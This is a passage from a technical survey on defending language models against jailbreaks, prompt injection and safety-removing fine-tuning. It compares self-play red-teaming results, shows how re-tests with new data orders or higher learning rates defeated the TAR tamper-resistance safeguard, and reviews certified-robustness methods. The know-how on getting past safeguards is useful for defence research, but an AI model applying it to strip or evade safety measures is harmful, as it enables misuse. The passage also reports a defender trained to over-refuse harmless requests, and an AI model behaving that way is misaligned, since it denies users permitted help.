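So an approximate equilibrium does give a worst-case guarantee if both a and d are small. If safe answers score 0, for example, the chance of a harmful answer is at most a + d on every prompt. (If helpful answers can score up to 1, sampling weakens this guarantee in the same way as before.)

Even when the average loss in training is low, a can be large. If the attacker sends some prompt with probability p and the defender's answer has loss L, that prompt adds only pL to the average loss. With p equal to one in a million and L = 1, the defender could gain only 0.000001 by fixing its answer. In 26,000 random draws, the prompt has less than a 3% chance of appearing even once. But an attacker who always sent it would gain almost the full loss of 1, so a is close to 1.

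As with image classifiers, showing that a is small would require ruling out every better attack.

The stricter equilibrium has the same weakness. If the defender is within ε of its best response on average, its shortfall on a prompt of probability p can be as large as ε/p. AdvGame's KL penalty ensures that every prompt the original attacker model could write has some probability, so in an exact equilibrium the defender must respond optimally to all of them. In an approximate equilibrium, it can respond poorly to the rare ones because they barely affect its average.

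Liu and colleagues report that their defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% in training, and suggest that training had moved close to the safe region the theorem predicts. But their five trained models failed on 21% to 54% of the adversarial harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. The trained attacker evidently missed many of the attacks that work.

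### How the trained defenders performed

Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites half of 26,000 WildJailbreak requests as attacks, then answers the rewritten and the original requests. Half of the data is harmless requests, so refusing everything isn't a winning strategy. A separate model, WildGuard, judges the results. The attacker's and defender's reasoning is hidden from each other.

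Wen and colleagues object that sharing weights forces one model to learn opposing goals. Their method, MAGIC, uses separate models and gives the attacker supervised training before the game begins. It then freezes each player in turn while the other trains. AdvGame also uses separate models but updates them together, and its judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. AdvGame samples training data from a running average of each player's weights, which makes training more stable.

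The MAGIC and AdvGame studies both tested Qwen2.5-7B and its published Self-RedTeam version. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The first three rows use fixed prompts. In the last three, an automated attacker searches for prompts that work. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, while GCG's may be unreadable.

| Test | Original, MAGIC study | Self-RedTeam, MAGIC study | MAGIC | Original, AdvGame study | Self-RedTeam, AdvGame study | AdvGame |
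|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 36.3 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| DAN | 32.7 | 32.3 | 4.3 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

Both newer methods beat Self-RedTeam on nearly every test. The two studies also independently confirm most of Self-RedTeam's gains. The exception is DAN, where Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%, but neither of the other teams found any real improvement. Different judges or a different version of the trained model could explain the difference.

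Comparing MAGIC directly with AdvGame is harder, because the judges and attack settings differ. Qwen3Guard, which also supplied MAGIC's training reward, judged the fixed prompts, while GPT-4o judged the searched attacks. The choice of judge may matter a lot. On HarmBench's plain harmful requests, the two judges gave similar success rates for the original model, 25.0% and 25.6%, but for the MAGIC-trained model, Qwen3Guard's figure was 1.9% and GPT-4o's was 13.4%. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that MAGIC overfitted to its own judge, since Self-RedTeam, which trained with WildGuard, shows a similar one (4.7% against 19.4%). But an equilibrium theorem guarantees safety only as measured by the training judge, and another judge may rate the same model as less safe.

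AdvGame's weakest result on Qwen is against GCG. Its KL penalty keeps the attacker close to readable text, and Paulus and colleagues leave unreadable attacks to separate filters. This is model error, because the training attacker belongs to a narrower class than the test attacker. On Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame also reduced compliance with harmless requests that resemble attacks from 98.8% to 69.9%, compared with a fall from 100% to 94.4% on Qwen. The team attributes the larger fall on Llama to a weaker attacker, which covered fewer requests of this kind in training.

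Attacks spread over several turns remain hard to resist. In the MAGIC study, an attacker allowed ten strategies per harmful request succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the original model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC.

### Whether the attacker needs to keep learning

The case for training both players is that a defender can overfit to a fixed attacker. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless in training but did worse than a self-play defender on most held-out tests. The Qwen2.5-14B versions of both defenders also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general ability. Of the adversarial WildJailbreak prompts, 50.5% succeeded against the fixed-attack version and 37.2% against the self-play version. On DAN, the success rates were about equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

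An attacker can also overfit to a fixed defender. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, one tactic came to make up 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%.

In AdvGame, keeping the attacker fixed raised the success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6% and on DAN from 10.3% to 15.0%, but made little difference on HarmBench (5.1% against 4.7%).

MAGIC's comparison gave the opposite result on safety. When the defender was trained against a frozen attacker, 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 19.8% for the full method, which also trains the attacker. The defender trained against the frozen attacker resisted more attacks because it was more inclined to refuse. It complied with 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, compared with 94.5% for the full method, and its win rate on general instructions was 23.5%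 instead of 33.2%. In this experiment, training the attacker too made the defender more useful but somewhat less resistant to attacks.

### GPT-Red and several defenders

OpenAI has run the largest published experiment of this kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attacker that starts from GPT-5.5 and trains with about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. The attacker specializes in prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a message, web page or file to make a model disobey its developer or user. It earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

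GPT-Red can try drafts on the defender before it submits a final attack. This matches the order of events at release, where an attacker experiments on a model whose weights are already fixed. In a test with an untrained attacker, refining one attack over several queries worked better than using the same number of queries on independent attempts.

In a smaller experiment before the main run, the team compared self-play with training against two frozen attackers, only one of which could query the defender. The self-play defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust to held-out direct injections. This is good evidence for self-play on that task, especially since even the frozen attacker with query access produced a weaker defender. The team also tried training only the attacker. That attacker was stronger against the defender it had trained on, but weaker against others and more likely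 to repeat one style of attack.

Self-play against a single defender often narrowed the attacker's range of attacks too, so Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each opponent. Training against many defenders broadens a developer's search for failures, but the search still covers only weaknesses that some defender in the group has and that the attacker finds.

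OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The team trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with several datasets and the whole domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the held-out group, although some grading errors make a perfect score impossible. In a separate test, GPT-Red generated new attacks against each model in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, and it succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. After the team corrected one grading error, none of the human-written attacks from that competition succeeded.

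The 4% figure comes from the same attacker whose attacks GPT-5.6 trained on, so a different attacker of equal strength might do better. The comparisons with earlier models don't isolate GPT-Red's effect, because GPT-5.6 differs from them in other ways and models since GPT-5.2 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. The human-written attacks are a more independent test, but they were fixed before GPT-5.6 existed and so could not be adapted to it. GPT-Red's training usually limits the attacker to one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and includes less practice on attacks that use images or several turns. Like the other three methods, it doesn't cover an attacker who can change the defender's weights.

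## Independent tests of safeguards trained against simulated fine-tuning

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. The developer is the leader in this game because it can't change the weights after release, and whoever fine-tunes them is the follower. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presented TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a model against simulated followers, and reported that its safeguards could withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Outside researchers then repeated three of the reported attacks with the training data in new random orders. The most successful run of each attack restored most of the knowledge that the safeguard was meant to block.

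### How TAR simulates an attacker

TAR's objective is to

minimize λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ) over θ.

Here θ is the released weights, attack(θ) is the weights after fine-tuning, and E is the average over a set of simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the fine-tuned model is still safe, and L_retain is low when the released model keeps its ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses.

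The main application blocks knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The attacker minimizes cross-entropy by fine-tuning the model to predict text from one of these fields. The defender could maximize the same cross-entropy, which would make the game minimax. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to raise the attacker's loss in the first few fine-tuning steps, but the loss stayed low at later steps. They had more success with an L_TR that rewards entropy, although the problem is then no longer minimax. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next word the same probability.

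Training starts from a model with an initial safeguard, which scrambles its internal representations of the restricted text. Each leader step then works as follows:

1. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps with one of the simulated attacks.
2. At intervals along this run, compute the gradient of L_TR at the copy's current weights.
3. Average these gradients, add the gradient of L_retain at the original weights, and use the weighted sum to update the original weights.

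Applying the fine-tuned copy's gradient to the original weights is a straight-through estimator, which treats the change made by fine-tuning as a constant. Adversarial training treats a change to pixels the same way, and Danskin's theorem justifies this if the attacker has found the change that maximizes the leader's loss. The theorem does not justify it for TAR, because TAR's simulated attacker minimizes a different loss and stops after 64 steps.

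The biosecurity version took 750 leader steps and drew on six simulated attacks. At one run per leader step, training required 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, or 64 per run. Simulating 1,000-step attacks would raise the total to 750,000 steps, while a real attacker needs to run those 1,000 steps only once.

### The original results

The table gives the first version's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as percent accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to each field. Guessing scores 25%. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over up to 28 attacks, most with 1,000 steps and some with 5,000.

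| Restricted field | No safeguard | Best of four other methods, after fine-tuning | TAR, before fine-tuning | TAR, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 57.2 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 42.3 | 29.2 | 27.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 39.4 | 26.3 | 29.5 |

The biosecurity safeguard also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.9%.

TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Before fine-tuning, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the ordinary one, so the safeguard made the released model easier to jailbreak.

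Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated attacks between 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and tested each version with a 1,000-step attack on new data. The attacker's loss stayed high for a while and then fell. With longer simulations, it stayed higher and took longer to fall. This suggests that using more computation to simulate longer attacks could give more protection, but the comparison covers a single attack and measures the attacker's loss instead of the knowledge the attacker recovered.

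Some of TAR's resistance may come from fine-tuning attacks damaging the model. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when accuracy on the restricted questions stays low after an attack, accuracy on ordinary questions is low too. A version without the initial safeguard scored 47.3% on the restricted biosecurity questions before the attacks and averaged 35.5% after them, so fine-tuning lowered the score that the attacker wanted to raise. A broken model is useless to an attacker, but this protection lasts only until someone finds a way to fine-tune the model without breaking it.

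### The same attacks in a new random order

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the published biosecurity model with TAR's own code. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, with different random seeds. The model's accuracy was about 25% before fine-tuning. The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy only to about 45%. Those results were within the range Qi and colleagues observed, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the score of the model without a safeguard.

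An attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result. If a safeguard withstands 80% of independent runs, an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of breaking it at least once.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and found a bug that helps explain why they had missed it. A data-loading library had used its default seed instead of their random seeds, so their test attacks presented the data only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used in training.

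The attacks were also generally more consistent and successful when Qi and colleagues used standard training software. A slightly modified version of one attack, which had sometimes failed, then reliably restored most of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on data with none of the restricted material also restored much of the accuracy, which suggests that TAR had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

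An earlier release of the model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when the questions came in a different prompt format. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to restricted material in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and trained a new model on cleaned data. Qi and colleagues found that the new model no longer had this weakness but often answered basic biology questions with nonsense. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model.

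They also object to averaging results over attacks. In the biosecurity test, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same basic method with different settings. The original tests had already shown that one other kind of fine-tuning largely broke the safeguard, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. If 26 attacks left a model at 28% and two brought it to 70%, the average would be only 31%, even though a real attacker would use one of the two that work.

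Qi and colleagues found the same sensitivity to data order in RepNoise, a safeguard that pushes a model's representations of harmful text toward random noise. RepNoise doesn't train against simulated fine-tuning, so the approximations in TAR's bilevel problem can't be the only reason safeguards look more durable than they are.

### A narrower claim

Tamirisa and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in August 2024 and the current one in February 2025. The table compares the biosecurity results in the two versions.

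| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Longest fine-tuning attack resisted | 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Test attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Average accuracy after fine-tuning | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| General knowledge | 54.9% | 54.7% |

The average after fine-tuning rose even though the attacks became shorter. Each attack's result is now an average over three random seeds. In their reply, Tamirisa and colleagues say that the plateau is consistent across data orders for 500 steps and varies after that. They stress that 500 steps is still far more than the 64 they simulated, and that this resistance is much better than that of earlier methods.

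The re-tests don't directly refute this narrower claim, because those attacks ran for 1,000 steps. Qi and colleagues accept that such safeguards may increase the resources an attacker needs in some cases. They recommend limiting each claim to a stated set of attacks, much as one rating for safes certifies resistance to an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The 500-step claim is closer to this form, but it rests on a sample of attacks. It also has exceptions within that limit, since Tamirisa and colleagues say it holds for "nearly all" of their attacks.

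### A systematic search for the worst case

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test for tampering, which includes fine-tuning and direct changes to a model's internal representations. They cite a 2025 review which found that papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defences withstood several hundred in outside tests.

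They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering, for 7,560 trials in all. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. To exclude attacks that merely break the model, they counted only trials in which the model lost at most 10% of its accuracy on a general-knowledge test.

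The worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published safeguards. As with any attack, each score is a lower bound on the true worst case, apart from some measurement noise.

The published TAR model had a worst-case score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same Llama model without added safeguards. But even before any tampering, its general-knowledge accuracy was about 18%, while the unprotected model's was about 45%. Of that drop, 8 percentage points came from answers that didn't follow the required format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

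Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. None of the seven withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. These tests measure refusal of harmful requests, so they don't check TAR's biosecurity claim.

### Which error was responsible

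TAR's failures have three possible explanations. The simulated attacks may have been too short (inner error), the straight-through estimator may have given the wrong gradient (gradient error), or the set of simulated attackers may have been too narrow (model error).

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a bound that separates the first two. If the defender simulates K steps and the real attack takes T, then for small step sizes η the relative gradient error is at most about

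η[M₋T + M₊G(T − K)].

M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and G limits how steep the attacker's loss can be relative to the defender's. The first term comes from ignoring how the attack responds to the released weights, and the second from stopping the simulation early. If M₋ and M₊G are equal, then for K = 64 and T = 500 the terms are in the ratio 500 to 436, so simulating the whole attack would remove a little under half of the bound. The rest would remain as long as the defender ignored the attack's response to the weights. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't show which error was larger in TAR.

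The training records suggest that gradient error wasn't the main problem, since the leader learned to resist its simulated attackers almost completely despite its inexact gradient. By the end of training, entropy was high at every step of the simulated attacks. In the refusal version, the model preferred refusals in nearly 100% of comparisons throughout these attacks, yet 63.9% of jailbreaks succeeded after the test attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues measured the training figures on copies they had fine-tuned, so gradient error couldn't have distorted them.

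Gradient error could still have led training to a fragile solution when a more robust one existed, or worsened the loss of ordinary abilities. Training two models that differ only in how they compute the gradient would test this directly, but none of these experiments does so. Tamirisa and colleagues note that differentiating through the attack may not be feasible.

There is better evidence that short simulations contributed. The plateau lasted longer when the simulated attacks were longer, and the current TAR model becomes less reliable after 500 steps. Hossain and colleagues also compared full-strength attacks with weakened ones of at most 64 steps. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster lowered the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, and a version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on another. Against the full-strength attack, every score was at least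 0.82. But the weakened attacks also used much less harmful data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

The length of the simulated attack also doesn't explain why TAR lasted well beyond 64 steps. Suppose a safeguard depends on a single weight staying above 1, and each step of an attack shrinks that weight by 1%. A leader that simulates 64 steps would set the weight to about 1.9, and the safeguard would fail at step 65. TAR lasted much longer, so its protection must work differently. Qi and colleagues found that gradients became extremely large in the first few steps of the attacks that TAR resisted best, and they suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. An attack that avoided this instability recovered most of the lost accuracy. If they are right, simulating 64 steps was enough to train the model to disrupt an attack at the start, but the model had little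 protection against an attack that got past the start.

The clearest evidence is for model error. Tamirisa and colleagues trained two versions with 64-step simulations, one that included a particular type of attack and one that didn't. Including it reduced accuracy after 500-step attacks of that type from 58.7% to 29.7%. Average accuracy over all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, which implies a drop of about 8 points for the 24 attacks of other types. No other difference between the two versions was reported, so neither simulation length nor the gradient method can explain the improvement.

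The failures under new data orders probably involve both inner error and model error. The order made little difference during the first 500 steps, but after that the safeguard failed under some orders and not others.

Adding more types of simulated attacker therefore helps, but a developer has to know which types to add. Tamirisa and colleagues added the missing type because it had broken earlier versions of their model. If someone discovers another such attack after the weights are public, the developer can train a better model but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

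## Mathematical certificates that bound the follower from the safe side

Attacks and simulated fine-tuning give a lower bound on the worst-case harm, whereas a certificate gives an upper bound. To compute one, a verifier replaces the set of outcomes the follower can reach with a larger set that contains them and is easier to analyse. If the larger set contains no harm, the system is safe against that follower. Guarding against every near-optimal answer, as described earlier, uses the same idea. A crude approximation can't make such a guarantee false, but it can make a safe system fail the check, and training a model to pass usually makes it less accurate.

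### A small example

Suppose a classifier's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score, is

m(u) = 1.5 − relu(u) − relu(−u),

where the attacker picks u between −1 and 1, and relu(z) is the larger of z and zero. The classifier makes an error if the margin falls below zero. One of the two relu terms is always zero and the other equals |u|, so the margin is 1.5 − |u|. Its lowest value is 0.5, at u = −1 and u = 1, and the classifier is safe.

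A gradient attack that starts at u = 0 never moves, because the slopes of the two terms cancel there, so it returns a margin of 1.5. If the constant were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the same attack would return a margin of 0.5 when the true worst case is −0.5. A random starting point would fix the problem here, but in a large network nobody knows which starting points are good enough.

Interval bounds track only the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. Both relu terms lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2 and the margin is at least −0.5. This bound is valid but can't confirm that the classifier is safe, because it ignores that the two terms can't both equal 1.

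A linear relaxation keeps more information by bounding each term with a straight line in u. Between −1 and 1, relu(u) is at most (1 + u)/2 and relu(−u) is at most (1 − u)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels u and leaves 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. The bound is exact here because the lines touch the curves at u = −1 and u = 1, where the margin is smallest. In a deep network, the lines usually leave some slack, which can build up from layer to layer.

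Branch and bound splits the problem and bounds each part separately. For u between 0 and 1, relu(−u) is zero, so even interval bounds give a margin of at least 0.5. The other half works the same way, so one split proves the classifier safe. In general, the verifier keeps splitting until every part has a positive bound, it finds an actual error, or it runs out of time. Each relu whose input may have either sign can double the number of parts, so the running time can grow exponentially.

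### What verifiers prove about image classifiers

When one of these methods succeeds, it proves that no permitted change to a given image alters a given network's answer. The proof is not probabilistic, but rounding errors or bugs in the verifier could still produce a false certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reduces the risk of bugs by using a formally verified certifier. On MNIST, its certified accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the best unverified result, 95.7%.

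The main limit is scale. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it solved only 62.5% of the problems on vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tests tighter relaxations on networks including one with about 1.05 million parameters, while language models have billions.

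How a network is trained affects how much a verifier can prove about it. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a teacher network against PGD attacks. They then train a student of the same design to match the teacher's answers on attacked images while lowering an interval bound on the student's worst-case loss. This mixed objective is not an upper bound on that loss, but the certificate is still valid because α,β-CROWN checks the trained network separately. The table gives accuracy in percent.

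| Data and limit | Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78 | 33.16 | about 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

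The student's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%. The teacher's could be anywhere from near zero to 41.99%, so it may well be more robust than the student, but nobody can prove it. The "about 0" entries are rough because they mean the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. If it could prove 26% of all images robust in that time, it would still fail on all ten about 5% of the time.

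The student loses almost 20 points of ordinary accuracy at 8/255 in exchange for its certificate. The best certified result at that limit in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, from SortNet, whose design limits how fast its outputs can change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes designs of this kind as the state of the art at 8/255. The best network on the public leaderboard reaches 73.71% under AutoAttack, but it was trained on far more data.

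### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

For a trained network, a tighter relaxation proves at least as much as a looser one. However, *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that training with interval bounds often gives higher certified robustness than training with tighter relaxations. One explanation, which Melis and colleagues cite, is that tighter relaxations make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimize.

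Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, add that training with interval bounds changes the network so that those bounds become tight, unlike the other training methods they studied. Suppose the margin in the small example is 1.5 − a·relu(u) − b·relu(−u), with a and b positive. The true worst case is 1.5 minus the larger of a and b, while the interval bound is 1.5 − a − b. Training can close the gap by pushing b to zero, which makes the network easy to certify but removes a feature that was already safe at a = b = 1.

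Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four methods based on interval bounds and compared them over a range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. With perturbations of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, newer methods that also train on attacks did best. At 8/255, progress had stalled and the original interval method was still competitive.

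Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test images, which inflates the results. When they used separate images for tuning, every method did worse. The proofs for individual images remain valid, but certified accuracy on new images will probably be lower than the published figures.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that if Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ produces the top class with probability at least p, for p above ½, no change of length less than

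R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here length is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The proof covers every classifier that gives the top class with probability p around the original input. In the worst of these, the top class fills a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. Moving the input a distance d toward the boundary lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches ½ at d = R. If p is all that is known about the classifier, no method can prove a larger radius.

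In practice, p has to be estimated from samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which takes 100,000 samples and computes a lower confidence limit for p. If the limit is ½ or less, the method abstains. Otherwise, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image, so certifying 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates. Even if all 100,000 samples get the same label, this procedure can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but also makes the image harder to recognize.

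The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original network without noise loses it.

### Language models and altered prompts

Prompts consist of separate tokens, so smoothing for language models masks or replaces tokens at random. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply this to a safety detector that screens prompts. If each token is masked with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens, all the changes are hidden with probability β^d. The detector's average score on a harmful prompt therefore falls from p to no less than

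p − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.9, p = 0.95 and a threshold of ½, this certifies changes to five tokens but not six. The detector then has to recognize harm from about a tenth of the prompt.

Replacing tokens at random gives certificates at least as strong as masking them does. With random replacement, a detector based on GPT-4o could withstand changes to 2.02 tokens on average, and one based on Llama-3-8B could withstand 6.41 when the attacker could alter only a padded region after the prompt. The paper's strongest attack used a much longer suffix of 20 tokens, yet the smoothed defences still had a measured robustness of 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues think their true robustness is much lower, because randomness hampers the attack's search and 20 tokens are enough to change what a prompt asks for.

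These certificates cover the detector's decision, not the language model's answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to generated answers by adding a judge that sorts them into classes such as harmful and harmless. The guarantee then depends on a known limit on the judge's error rate. Standard smoothing also needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, which is impractical for large models.

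SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. Its certificate, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that an attack always fails once some number k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a failure probability estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but an attacker can search for prompts that survive more changes than the attacks in the sample did.

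Smoothing can also make a model less useful. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) remove random tokens from the user's part of the prompt and train Llama-3 to cope with the gaps. Their model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that change characters. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2% in tests, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that rate and covers only a limited number of changed tokens.

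Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, report lower bounds on the probability that a model stays safe throughout a conversation. For GPT-4o, the bounds are 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten, when the attacker may change up to five characters of a reference message in each turn.

These figures are not reliable certificates. The theorem requires worst-case probabilities over all conversation states, but the experiments estimate its inputs from samples, using groups of similar states found in 500 safe conversations. The results also conflict with the formulas. The combined bound equals the bound from these groups alone times a factor of at most 1, so it can't be higher. Yet for Llama-2 over five turns, the paper reports 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for the groups alone.

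Another approach is to limit a model's answers to its intended subject, such as customer support. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that an adversarial user gets an answer outside that subject. This suits narrow applications, but an answer can be on topic and still harmful.

### Altered training data

Certificates can also cover an attacker who tampers with training data. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split the data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote on every token. Changing one training example can affect only one model's vote. If the leading token is at least 2k + 1 votes ahead, changing k examples can't alter the result. For example, if the leading token has 70 votes, the second 20 and a harmful third 10,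 changing up to 24 examples can't alter the output, and making the harmful token win would take at least 30.

This proof involves no sampling error and doesn't assume that the original data are clean. Ghitu and Wicker certify some tool calls by an AI agent against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences, they certify stretches of eight tokens. The main drawback is that every model in the ensemble has to run for each answer at deployment.

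*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds all the weights that gradient training could reach on tampered data. This gives an upper bound on the harm when the follower is a training process, which a safeguard against fine-tuning would need. However, the method assumes that the attacker can change only a limited number of examples, and someone who fine-tunes a published model can choose all the data.

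### Altered weights

For fine-tuning attacks, a useful certificate would be a proven minimum number of training steps that an attacker needs. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to provide one in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* by enlarging some of a model's weights and adding layers that cancel the effect on its outputs. This makes the loss surface so steep that ordinary training has to take tiny steps. They prove that the method slows training for an attacker who doesn't try to get around it, but also that an attacker who understands it can restore fast training with a linear increase in model size.

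The same paper shows how much an uncertified safeguard can depend on the attacker's settings. A TAR-protected version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 31% on biosecurity questions after 510 steps at a very low learning rate. At five times that rate, it reached 61% in about 126 steps.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model doesn't provide a certificate either. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues distinguish a certificate for one specified attack from a robust certificate, which covers every attack in a stated family. They prove that the amount of information left in a model can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. For example, a model that always outputs θ = 0 contains no information about a secret number s. If an attacker trains it on the loss ½(θ − s)², one gradient step of size 1 sets θ to s.

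The test used two 6.9-billion-parameter models, one trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. Multiplying one set of attention weights by 8 and dividing a matching set by 8 leaves a model's outputs unchanged but alters how fast it learns. After 293 fine-tuning steps, this rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy on the attack's training questions from 58.5% to 69.3%, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On new questions, the filtered model still scored lower, at 54.0% against 60.0%, though this difference is uncertain with only three runs per model. Filtering may still help, but the number of steps one attack needs is not a guaranteed minimum for others.

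### The attackers a certificate leaves out

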